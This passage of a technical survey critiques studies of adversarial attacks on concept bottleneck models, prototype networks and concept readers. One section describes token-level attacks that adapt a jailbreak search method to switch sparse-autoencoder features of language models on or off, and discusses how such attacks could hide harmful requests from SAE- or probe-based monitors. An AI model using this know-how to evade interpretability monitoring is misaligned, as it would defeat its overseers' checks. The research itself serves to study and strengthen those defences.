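He goes further in his main theorem, claiming that if two concept changes have different lengths, the longer one needs a larger pixel perturbation, and the two perturbations differ in size by at least 1/L times the difference in length. This doesn't follow, because the Lipschitz constant gives only a lower bound for each perturbation, and subtracting two lower bounds doesn't give a lower bound on the difference between the actual values.

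A two-pixel input is enough for a counterexample. Let h(x) = (x₁, 0.1x₂), which is invertible and has L = 1. Changing the second concept by 0.5 takes a pixel change of 5, while changing the first concept by 1 takes a pixel change of only 1. The theorem would require the larger concept change to take a pixel change at least 0.5 greater than the smaller one does, but it takes one-fifth as much.

A head with a larger ρ could therefore be easier to attack if its new boundary lies in a direction in which h is steep. A larger ρ raises the lower bound ρ/L if L stays the same, but SPECTRA doesn't limit L, and Sridhar doesn't measure it. The evidence from pixel attacks consists of two example images, one with PGD and one with random noise, in which the baseline's label changes and SPECTRA's does not. He doesn't report accuracy under attack across a test set, so the preprint does not establish that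 SPECTRA protects even the label against pixel attacks. He also doesn't report the accuracy of the concepts after SPECTRA training.

### Flagging labels that disagree with their concepts

A system can warn the user when the label and the concepts don't fit together, instead of correcting the label. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues automated this check for ordinary image classifiers in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020). They defined one concept for every pair of classes, such as "whatever dogs and cats share". CIFAR-10 has ten classes, which gives 45 concepts, and nine of them should be present in any image of a dog. A program can check these concepts even though people can't recognise most of them.

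In the main experiments, a new output layer detects the concepts from the features of an already trained classifier, which predicts the label without using the concepts. The defence accepts the prediction if the detected concepts match the list for the predicted class closely enough. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the match had to be perfect.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, 91% of predictions passed the check, and 93% of those were correct, compared with 48% of those that failed. The check also flagged at least 98% of the images from three of the four label attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 41% of those from DeepFool. It flagged at least 99% for every attack on Fashion-MNIST and about half on CIFAR-100. However, it also rejected 30% of clean Fashion-MNIST images, although the classifier had labelled 77% of these correctly.

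Those attacks targeted only the label. Nanda and colleagues then modified PGD to target both a wrong label and the concepts that belong to it. This joint attack can pass the check, but it needed much larger perturbations. The average L2 distance rose from 0.31 to 5.31 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.26 to 3.16 on Fashion-MNIST. In a survey, people recognised 85% of the images from the joint attack as perturbed, but did no better than guessing on images from the label-only attack.

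This is an obstacle for an attacker, but its size is uncertain. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation (5.62) was larger than the average (5.31), so some images probably needed far less than the average. A better attack might also need less. The label and the concepts come from the same hidden features, so an attacker could try to match the features of a real image from the wrong class, which would usually produce both the wrong label and concepts that fit it.

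Nanda and colleagues did not test concept attacks, but the check should catch them easily. Each class has only one correct list of concepts, so any change to the list contradicts an unchanged label. This also means the user learns nothing from the concepts beyond the label. In the knee example, by contrast, many combinations of bone spurs and joint narrowing fit the same grade, so an attacker can replace one with another without creating a contradiction.

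### When a correct label is enough

Protecting the label is enough when a system acts only on the label and nobody reads or edits the concepts. A car that must stop at a no-entry sign does not need to report the sign's colour correctly. RNPC is a sensible design for such systems if the classes differ in enough attributes, although it still needs testing against attacks on the label.

The doctor with the knee X-ray relies on the findings behind the grade as well as the grade itself, so a correct label is not enough. The same is true for an engineer looking for errors in the concepts, or an auditor checking whether a decision rested on acceptable grounds.

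RNPC could hide some of the damage by showing the nearest valid combination instead of the recogniser's output, so the user would see 6-3-7 rather than 9-3-7. This works for the digits because only one valid triple is close enough. For knees, it would have the same problem as AGAIN's repairs, because the grade does not determine the findings.

A head that ignores false concepts can also ignore a user's corrections. If someone changes the 6 in a correctly read 6-3-7 to a 9, RNPC treats the change as a misreading and still answers 16. If SPECTRA does make the label depend on 204 concepts changing at once, correcting two of them would not change the label. Yet in simulations by Koh and colleagues, correcting two concepts made the knee grades noticeably more accurate.

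## Comparisons of networks with and without a concept layer

The defences so far all start from a network that already has a concept layer. Published findings seem to conflict on whether adding that layer makes a network easier or harder to attack. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* that concept models are inherently more robust than ordinary networks. But Sinha and colleagues had found that an attacker could erase about half or more of a concept model's concepts without changing the label.

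### One architecture, three kinds of training

Rasheed and colleagues compared a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) on digits and birds. All three have the same layers, so any difference in robustness must come from the training. On birds, an Inception V3 backbone outputs 112 numbers, and a linear head uses them to predict the species. The two CBMs are trained to make these numbers match the concept labels, whereas the CNN is trained only on the species label.

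The comparison measured the accuracy of a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and a CNN under PGD attacks on the label with an L∞ budget. On clean digits, the three networks were about equally accurate. At budgets above 0.1, the sequential CBM led the joint CBM by 2.15 percentage points and the CNN by 3.67. On birds, the CNN was the most accurate on clean photographs and at budgets from 0.0005 to 0.001. Above that, the sequential CBM was the most accurate, and at 0.005 it led the joint CBM by 9.03 points and the CNN by 10.7.

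These budgets are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 levels out of 255, roughly a sixth of what Hoffmann and colleagues allowed on the same photographs. The digit result is also a weak test of a concept layer. Ten of the digit concepts record which digit the image shows, so the sequential encoder learns to predict the label, much as the CNN does.

Adversarial training removed the advantage. After training on PGD examples, the CNN was slightly ahead on digits and about 9 points ahead of both CBMs on birds. On birds, the CNN was also more robust to perturbation budgets it had not been trained on. On digits, the joint CBM was the most robust to larger budgets after training at 0.05 or 0.1, but it and the CNN were almost identical after training at higher budgets. Rasheed and colleagues also tried two other label attacks, C&W and DeepFool, on the adversarially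 trained networks. The CNN did best against both on birds, and the results on digits were mixed.

They did not run those two attacks on the undefended networks, so the claim that CBMs are inherently more robust is supported only by the PGD results. Gradient masking, the problem raised earlier with RCL, could produce the same lead without any real robustness.

A further experiment added concepts to the digit data one at a time, such as whether the digit has a closed loop. The CNN always had the lowest accuracy under attack. The joint CBM's accuracy started close to the CNN's, overtook the sequential CBM's at the fourth added concept, and then rose and fell as more were added. The digit determines each of these concepts, so they give the network no information beyond the ten digit concepts. The fluctuations are probably due more to chance variation in training than to the number of concepts.

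### Does a concept layer filter out the attack?

Rasheed and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They define a network's vulnerability as the length of the gradient of its output with respect to the image. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of one factor for the concept encoder h and one for the head. They argue that h discards irrelevant variation and that the head works on a compressed input, so the product must be smaller than the gradient of an ordinary network.

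The conclusion doesn't follow, because the chain rule splits the CNN's gradient in the same way. The derivation doesn't establish that the CBM's factors are smaller than the CNN's, and ordinary CBM training doesn't limit how steep h is.

Their second argument uses entropy. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the image X is known, and C stands for the concepts. They measure the effect of the concept layer as

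ΔI = H(Y|X, C) − H(Y|X)

and read a negative value as a sign of reliability. But the network computes C from X, so anyone who knows the image gains nothing from being told the concepts as well. The two entropies are equal, and ΔI is zero for every CBM.

They also use the inequality I(X;Y) ≥ I(C;Y), which means that the concepts contain no more information about the label than the image does. This is correct, but it holds for any hidden layer of any network. The difference between the two sides is information about the label that the concepts have lost, so it is relevant to classification. Both quantities are also averages over natural images, so they don't measure how the network behaves on an unnatural image that an attacker has chosen.

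Compression can't explain the result either, since the CNN also reduces each image to 112 numbers. A likelier explanation is that the concept labels give the encoder 112 targets per image instead of one, which may make it less reliant on a few fragile cues. Training a CNN to predict the concepts as a side task, without using them to predict the label, would test this.

### Pictures drawn from editable concepts

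In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026), Hanwei Zhang and four colleagues argue that earlier findings conflict because the studies mixed up different kinds of perturbation and different meanings of robustness. To separate these, Zhang's team perturbed generated pictures instead of photographs.

An image generator turns a latent code z, a list of random numbers, into a picture. Zhang and colleagues inserted a small autoencoder halfway through a trained generator. Its encoder turns the generator's internal features into a list of concepts, each represented by a pair of numbers for "present" and "absent", and its decoder turns the list back into features from which the generator finishes the picture. This allows two kinds of change:

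- A geometric perturbation adds noise of limited L2 length ε to z, which changes the picture gradually.
- A semantic perturbation picks τ concepts at random and swaps the two numbers in each pair, so that the generator draws, say, a bird without its black wings.

The bird generator has 15 editable concepts. The second dataset, RIVAL-10, contains about 26,000 photographs of ten everyday classes with 18 labelled attributes, all of which are editable in its generator.

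Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 classifier with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM), which projects the same trained backbone's features onto directions that represent concepts. The CBM's head then predicts the label from these projections. They kept only images that both networks labelled the same way, and used the shared label as the reference.

They took three measurements. The concept flip rate is the number of concepts that change state in the generator's own list, so it describes the picture and not the classifier. The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose predicted label changes. Decision function sensitivity is the distance the CBM's concept vector moves. These are some of the results on birds:

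| Change to the picture | Concepts flipped | Label flips, standard | Label flips, CBM | Shift in the CBM's concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise, ε = 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| noise, ε = 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 |
| noise, ε = 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 |
| one concept swapped | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| two concepts swapped | 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% | 2.57 |
| five concepts swapped | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
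| ten concepts swapped | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

The CBM's label changed slightly more often than the other network's at all nine settings tested. In paired tests on five random subsets of 200 pictures, all nine differences had p-values below 0.05. After a correction for running nine tests, only the difference for five swapped concepts remained significant (p = 0.032). The subsets may overlap, which would make their results more alike than those of independent samples. All the tests also use one trained pair of networks, so they provide little evidence about whether another pair would show the same gap.

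On RIVAL-10, both networks kept almost every label until the generator swapped ten concepts, when each changed about 6%.

A changed label may be correct here. If the generator gives a bird different wings and a different beak, the new image may show another species, in which case the old label would be wrong. Small pixel perturbations avoid this problem because they leave the bird unchanged. The flip rates measure sensitivity, but it is unclear how much sensitivity is desirable for large changes.

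The number of flipped concepts was also a poor predictor of label changes. Noise at ε = 0.3 flipped 2.14 concepts on average and changed 76.6% of the CBM's labels, while swapping exactly two concepts changed only 60.9%. The shift in the concept vector was a better predictor. Zhang and colleagues call the shifts after ten swaps limited, but they give no baseline, such as the typical distance between the concept vectors of two different birds.

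### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Random changes rarely hit a network's weakest point, so Zhang and colleagues also ran APGD-CE, a refined form of PGD, through the generator and classifier together. To change the classifier's label, one version of the attack alters the latent code and the other alters the generator's concept list. The table gives accuracy on generated bird images, with and without randomised smoothing (the vote over noisy copies described earlier).

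| Attacked space | Budget | Standard | CBM | Standard, smoothed | CBM, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| concept list | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| concept list | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The CBM resisted latent attacks better than the network without a concept layer, but it resisted concept attacks less well. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the conflicting findings, because the bottleneck filters out geometric changes but also gives the attacker a new way to attack the network.

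The first half of this is surprising, because the CBM had been slightly worse than the standard network under random noise in the same latent space. Both results can be true, since the worst direction need not resemble a typical one. But the CBM would also look more robust if the attack were worse at finding that direction in it, and they tried only this attack. The 3-point gap for concept attacks at the larger budget could easily be chance. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test set of 200 pictures, so the gap would be six pictures.

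The concept list belongs to the generator, and both classifiers receive only the finished picture, so it is also misleading to call the list a new attack surface of the CBM. The experiment measures how easily each network's label changes when someone edits the bird's features. A network that classifies by those features should respond more strongly to such edits.

Smoothing also gave certificates for both networks. With latent noise of standard deviation σ = 0.10, the standard network kept 81.7% of its bird labels, with an average certified radius of 0.103, while the CBM kept 77.2%, with an average radius of 0.092. On birds, the average number of concept swaps certified was at most 0.009 for either network, so hardly any label was certified against even one swap. On RIVAL-10, both networks had latent radii of about 2.5σ, which is close to the maximum that can be certified with 1,000 noisy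 copies, so the certificates don't show which network is more robust. All of these certificates are based on votes on the label, so none covers the CBM's explanation.

### Similar classes and longer lists of concepts

To find out when a concept layer helps, Zhang and colleagues added classes to RIVAL-10 that were similar or dissimilar to the original ten. The table shows the share of labels that changed under latent noise of ε = 0.5, with ten added classes and two backbones.

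| Backbone | Added classes | Standard | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | similar | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| ResNet-50 | dissimilar | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | similar | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | dissimilar | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Similar classes made both networks less stable. Zhang and colleagues infer that concept layers are particularly helpful when classes are similar, if the designer chooses the concepts carefully. The ResNet-50 results support this, but with DenseNet-161 the order is reversed. The bird results also contradict it, because the 200 species are far more alike than the RIVAL-10 classes, yet the CBM was the less stable network on them under random changes.

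They then lengthened the concept list from 18 to 27 and 36, using a language model to suggest the extra concepts. With ten concepts swapped, the CBM's labels changed in 5.7%, 9.3% and 3.1% of cases. They suggest that some of the new concepts are redundant while others are correlated and destabilise the CBM. However, the standard network, which has no concept layer, had rates within half a percentage point of these (5.8%, 9.4% and 2.7%), so nearly all of the variation must come from the pictures. A longer list changes what the generator can edit, and swapping ten concepts out of 36 is a different intervention from swapping ten out of 18.

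### A prototype network on the same pictures

Zhang and colleagues also ran the random perturbations on PixPNet, the part-prototype network with small receptive fields. On 400 generated birds that PixPNet and a ResNet labelled the same way, PixPNet's label changed more often in all four settings. Latent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changed 28.7% of PixPNet's labels and 24.0% of the ResNet's. Giving each of ten concepts a 20% chance of flipping changed 57.4% of PixPNet's labels and 54.3% of the ResNet's.

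The smoothing results are less clear. At σ = 0.10, PixPNet kept slightly more labels than the ResNet (82.9% against 81.7%) but had a much smaller certified radius (0.068 against 0.103). The ResNet's figures are identical to those from the CBM comparison, which used a different set of pictures, so small differences between the networks are weak evidence. Against a single concept flip, smoothing certified at most 1.75% of the 400 labels for either network.

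Zhang and colleagues did not deliberately attack PixPNet. They measured only the labels it predicted, so it is unknown whether its prototypes still matched the same parts of the bird.

They acknowledge broader limits. The images all come from a generator and may not behave like photographs, the experiments don't replace attacks on pixels, and the concept models are post-hoc, with a frozen backbone. The last limit matters most for the concept encoder h, because both classifiers use the same features and differ only in what they do with them. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about an encoder that learned its concepts from the start, as in the CBMs of Rasheed and colleagues.

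### A new label with the old concepts

In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Tobias Opsahl and Vegard Antun attacked CBMs with the method described earlier, which changes the label while keeping every concept on the same side of the 0.5 threshold.

An invented example shows why this is possible. A CBM gives a bird 0.95 for "black wing" and 0.45 for "curved beak". The head gives species A the wing score and species B the beak score plus 0.3, so A wins 0.95 to 0.75. An attacker then changes the concept scores to 0.60 and 0.49. The model still lists the black wing as present and the curved beak as absent, but B now wins 0.79 to 0.60. A user who sees only the list of present concepts gets the same explanation for a different species.

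Opsahl and Antun designed hybrid models in the same paper but ran the attack on an ordinary CBM. They tested the attack on birds and on ConceptShapes, a synthetic dataset in which the class is a pair of shapes and the concepts are features such as colour and stripes. The table shows how often the label changed with all concepts intact.

| Data | Their attack | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|
| birds, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
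| ConceptShapes, 10 classes, 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 classes, 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Even plain PGD, which ignores the concepts, left all 112 of them in place on about one bird in six.

The nominal budget of 1 hardly restricts the attack, but on birds the number and size of the steps do. With 300 steps of 0.000075, no pixel value can move by more than 0.0225, which is under 6 levels out of 255 even if the values run from 0 to 1. On the shapes, 800 steps of 0.001 could cover most of a pixel's range. The bird model was also poor, with 15 or more wrong concepts on about half of the test images. Such a model probably relies heavily on the exact scores, which would make the attack easier.

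Researchers call this reliance leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information about the label beyond whether the concept is present. One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. The CBM's label then can't change unless a concept does, so this attack can't succeed. Opsahl and Antun tried rounding for a different purpose and found that it made the CBM substantially less accurate at classifying birds.

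Rounding would not protect their hybrid models, which have connections from the image to the label that bypass the concepts. Rounding hardly affected these models' accuracy. An attacker could change the label through such a connection even if the concept scores stayed the same. SENN has a similar bypass in its coefficients θ.

A robust concept encoder therefore protects the label only if three further conditions hold. The head must receive all its information through the concepts, the encoder must keep the exact scores nearly constant as well as preserving the concept states, and the head must not amplify the small changes that remain. RCL and the present-or-absent certificates are designed to keep the concepts correct, and neither guarantees the label.

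### How much of the conflict remains

The four studies asked different questions:

| Study | Networks compared | Attacker's goal | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasheed and colleagues | CBMs and a CNN | wrong label | the sequential CBM is better at all but the smallest budgets, the CNN after adversarial training |
| Sinha and colleagues | CBMs with each other | other concepts, same label | attacks erase 44% to 67% of concepts in undefended CBMs |
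| Zhang and colleagues | post-hoc CBM and a standard network | wrong label, through a generator | depends on the perturbation, backbone and data |
| Opsahl and Antun | CBM alone | wrong label, same concepts | succeeds on 27% to 57% of images |

The findings of Rasheed and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues are compatible. Rasheed and colleagues never measured the concepts under attack, and Sinha and colleagues held the label fixed and did not test a network without concepts. A CBM can keep its label under PGD and still lose half of its concepts to a concept attack. *Interpretable but Fragile?* cites Sinha and colleagues for the view that a bottleneck can reduce robustness, but the experiments by Sinha and colleagues show only that the concepts inside it are fragile.

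Both studies rank sequential training above joint training, which is the one question they both address. Both also suggest that joint training may let features that merely correlate with the label into the concept scores. The evidence from Sinha and colleagues is uneven, as their knee results show, but the ranking is more credible because two different attacks support it.

Even when labels are considered separately from concepts, studies disagree on whether a concept layer protects the label. Rasheed and colleagues found that it does in undefended networks, while Zhang and colleagues found both protection and no protection in the same pair of networks. In Georgiades and colleagues' firmware experiment, a SENN was far less robust to PGD than an ordinary network. These results suggest that a concept layer has no consistent effect on label robustness and that how a network is trained matters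 more.

A direct test would run a label attack and a concept attack on the same networks with the same budget. Rasheed and colleagues could have run this test, because they used the digit concepts that Sinha and colleagues had created. For the CNN, the concept attack would need a substitute target, because an ordinary network has no concept scores unless someone reads them out of its hidden layers.

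## Attacks on concepts read from already trained networks

People also look for concepts in networks that have no concept layer. The hidden layers of such a network turn an input x into a list of numbers, the activations a(x). A concept reader r, built after training, translates these numbers into concepts, so r(a(x)) takes the place of the concept encoder's output h(x). Running the reader does not change the network's output.

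Reading concepts from an already trained network gives an attacker more freedom than a CBM does. A CBM's head computes the label from the concept scores, so an attack that changes the concepts but keeps the label has to find false scores that still produce that label. Suppose a network has two activations, its output depends only on the first, and a separate reader scores a concept by adding the two. Any perturbation that changes only the second activation then changes the concept score without changing the output.

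### Features of a language model

The usual reader for large language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents each token by hundreds or thousands of activations. The SAE rewrites these as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero:

z = φ(Wa + b)

W and b are learned weights, and φ sets all but the strongest scores to zero. A second layer reconstructs the activations from z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features and uses no concept labels. People or another language model name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

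*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) attacks published SAEs for the language models Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. The largest SAEs have about 131,000 features. The attacker may replace one token of the text or add one at the end. Some attacks try to change the whole set of active features, and others try to switch a single feature on or off. Both kinds can be untargeted or aim for the features of an unrelated text.

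The search adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding prompts that make a language model produce harmful output. Tokens can't change gradually as pixels can, so the attack uses the gradient only to pick the 300 most promising replacements at a position. It then tries a random batch of these, keeps the best, and repeats the process for 10 to 30 rounds.

### The effect of one token

Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two texts as the share of their strongest features that they have in common. They chose pairs of unrelated texts with an overlap below 30% (35% for the smallest model). The targeted attack nearly doubled the overlap. For example, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a sports headline from 27% to 61%. The untargeted attack cut the overlap between a text and its altered version to between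 20% and 30%, which is about the same as for two unrelated texts.

Attacks on single features succeeded for more than 60% of the chosen features, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. However, untargeted attempts to switch on a text's weakest features always failed. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these features are dead, meaning that no input activates them.

A determined attacker would probably do better than the reported rates, which are averages over every position in the text, because an attacker needs only the best position. The experiments also ran on a single GPU, and more computing power would allow a longer search.

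However, changing one token is not always a small change. The news headlines have only 5 to 10 tokens, and if an edit changes a headline's topic from sales to defenses, the headline should lose a feature for sales. Li and colleagues assume that the meaning of a text changes roughly in proportion to the number of edited tokens. That can't be right in general, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while substituting a synonym hardly affects it.

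They therefore also tested synonyms by asking another language model for 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced. Average overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, even though the replacements were not chosen to disturb the features. None of the strongest features they tracked switched off, so synonyms must mainly have affected weaker ones. The attack does far more damage than this baseline because it also removes strong features.

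The clearest examples come from features with published descriptions on the website Neuronpedia. One feature responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times and then hurled a radio, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the feature off at "hurled". The man still hurls the radio, so the feature should have stayed on. Li and colleagues give only a few such examples and no success rate.

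### Did the language model change as well?

Nothing in these attacks keeps the language model's output unchanged, as a concept attack requires, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often it changed. They made two indirect checks:

- They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one concept in the activations, on each dataset. The probes detected, for example, whether a request was harmful or a headline was about business. After the attacks, the share of texts in which a probe missed its concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by less than 2 in most cases.
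- They read summaries that the language models wrote of the original and altered texts. The summaries sometimes differed, but the inserted token rarely affected them.

Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not notably affect the language model's activations, but their evidence shows only that one broad topic per dataset remained detectable. The SAE computes its features from the activations alone, so the features cannot change unless the activations do. In one example, replacing the last word of a request for help with shoplifting dropped a feature's rank from 5th to 53,728th. The activations must have moved a long way in the direction that this feature measures, even if they hardly moved along the probe's direction. Li and colleagues don't report how far the activations moved overall.

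The probes kept working on the same activations where the SAE failed, but this doesn't show that they are more robust, because the attacks did not target them. Someone who wants to hide a harmful request from a probe would attack the probe.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* cites this work as a sign that interpretable representations can lack robustness. The experiments support that for the features people see, and Li and colleagues reasonably warn against using SAEs to monitor language models without further processing. But the experiments don't show how much of the problem lies in the SAE.

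### Training steadier autoencoders

Part of the problem lies in how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) select features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied SAEs that keep the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. They measured sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on a text remains active on a paraphrase of it. Features just above the cutoff disappeared from 94.1% of paraphrases, while those farthest above it disappeared from only 0.6%. A tiny change in the activations can therefore remove a feature when several features near the cutoff have almost the same score.

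Their remedy adds a penalty for each feature i that is active on the original text:

max(0, γ − (sᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

Here sᵢ(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase x′, B(x′) is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff, and γ is the desired lead. The table shows the average sensitivity of rare features. Huang and colleagues used the validation texts to choose the method and its settings.

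| Language model | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, validation texts | 58.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-2, new texts | 46.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.7% | 63.9% |

The gain on GPT-2 was substantial and came with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, but the other two models showed hardly any gain. Keeping fewer features had a similar effect. Lowering k from 128 to 32 raised sensitivity on GPT-2 by 14.8 points on average but increased reconstruction error.

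Some of the gain may also come from features that stay active regardless of meaning, since a feature that never switches off would look perfectly stable, as it would under max-sensitivity. After training with the penalty, features stayed active on 75.5% of true paraphrases, up from 69.0%. But the gap between true and mismatched paraphrases grew only from 23.8 to 24.8 percentage points, so features also became about 5.5 points more likely to stay active on a mismatched text.

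Huang and colleagues tested paraphrases, not attacks. With or without the penalty, the scores on either side of the cutoff were within 0.01 of each other in 54% of texts. Training that directly widened this gap quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity to 42.8%.

Another method alters the training text. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis before the language model processed them. They wanted to prevent absorption, in which a feature for "words starting with S" shrinks to "short words starting with S" because a more specific feature takes over the rest. With about 20 active features per token, the absorption score (higher is better) rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers that used the features also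 improved by 1.5 and 2.4 points on unfamiliar kinds of data, but remained worse than classifiers trained on the raw activations.

The training loss only measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations of the masked text. It doesn't compare the features of a text with those of its masked copy, so it doesn't directly reward stability. Masking sometimes made absorption slightly worse on Gemma when more features were active.

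*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) comes closer to a guarantee. It adds a penalty on the squared size of the features and proves that the ideal sparse code, which minimises the loss for a fixed set of feature directions, then has a finite Lipschitz constant. The proof doesn't cover the SAE's encoder, which only approximates the ideal code. The guarantee also starts from the activations, so it doesn't limit how far one changed token can move the activations themselves. Chaudhry and colleagues were mainly trying to prevent dead features.

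### Directions learned from example images

For image networks, an older way to read concepts is the concept activation vector (CAV). To find one for "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things and other pictures, runs them through the trained network, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups by their activations in one layer. The CAV points from the "other" side of the classifier's boundary to the "striped" side. The TCAV method then measures how often moving an image's activations in this direction would raise the score of a class such as "zebra".

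Some methods use example images from the user to define a concept, and an attacker can tamper with those images. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), Brown and Kvinge made subtle changes to such images and thereby changed the interpretation of the network. The attack targets the linear classifier used to read the concept, so it also works on other methods that use one, including a technique that generates images of what a part of the network responds to.

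Such an attack doesn't need access to the images the network later classifies, and it doesn't change the network. It resembles poisoning in this respect, and the simplest protection is to control where the example images come from. But the attack also depends on the network, because subtle changes to the pixels can mislead the linear classifier only if they change the activations of the example images.

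*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* provides more direct evidence that activations are fragile, because it compares them without a concept reader whose faults could explain the result. It tested five image classifiers on 42,000 images altered by three gradient-based label attacks, and on images carrying a conspicuous adversarial patch. The cosine similarity between the activations of clean and attacked images fell from layer to layer. In the final layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, it dropped to nearly 0.2 under PGD and a similar attack.

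However, a large change near the output is expected because the attacks were designed to change the label. The concept directions in these experiments also have no fixed names, because they came from an automatic decomposition of the activations rather than from labelled examples. The decomposition showed that attacks aimed at the same wrong label pushed the activations in similar directions, whatever the original image showed. If a CAV points partly in such a direction, its concept score would rise after the attack, even though nothing in the image had changed to justify the increase.

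*Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) introduces an attack on image networks that targets properties stated in terms of concepts instead of just the output. This attack is closer to the concept attacks on CBMs than ordinary label attacks are.

### A fragile reader or fragile activations

When r(a(x)) changes under attack, the activations may have moved a long way, or the reader may have overreacted to a small movement. If the network up to the chosen layer has Lipschitz constant Kₐ and the reader has Kᵣ, then for images

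‖r(a(x + δ)) − r(a(x))‖ ≤ KᵣKₐ‖δ‖

Retraining the reader can lower Kᵣ but has no effect on Kₐ. In the extreme case, a small perturbation gives a picture of a horse the same activations as a picture of a zebra. Every reader then outputs the same concepts for both, however robust it is to changes in the activations. Its output would be faithful to the network but would mislead a user who wants to know what is in the picture.

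To separate the two causes, one could perturb the activations directly and measure how much the reader's output changes. One could also measure how far an attack on the input moves the activations, compared with the distance between the activations of two ordinary inputs. The paraphrase experiments suggest that the reader is the cause, since the features that vanish are those close to the cutoff. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that readers are also unstable without an attacker, since SAEs from different training runs are likely to contain different concepts.

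Other results suggest that the vulnerability comes from the activations. Li and colleagues found that targeted attacks weakened in deeper layers while untargeted ones became stronger, which they attribute to the language model rather than the SAEs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compares SAEs for image networks with different amounts of adversarial training. With equally sparse features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. This suggests that the activations of robust networks are easier to describe with a few features, but it doesn't show that those features resist attack.

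A built-in concept encoder also has a backbone that computes activations and a last layer that turns them into concept scores, but its designer can train both. RCL, for example, adjusts the whole of h, so it can make both parts more stable. The fragility of SAEs and CAVs is therefore weak evidence about a CBM trained in this way. It is stronger evidence about post-hoc CBMs such as the one in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, whose concept directions are much like CAVs. Retraining those directions would not fix any fragility in the frozen backbone, so a defence like RCL would have to unfreeze the backbone.
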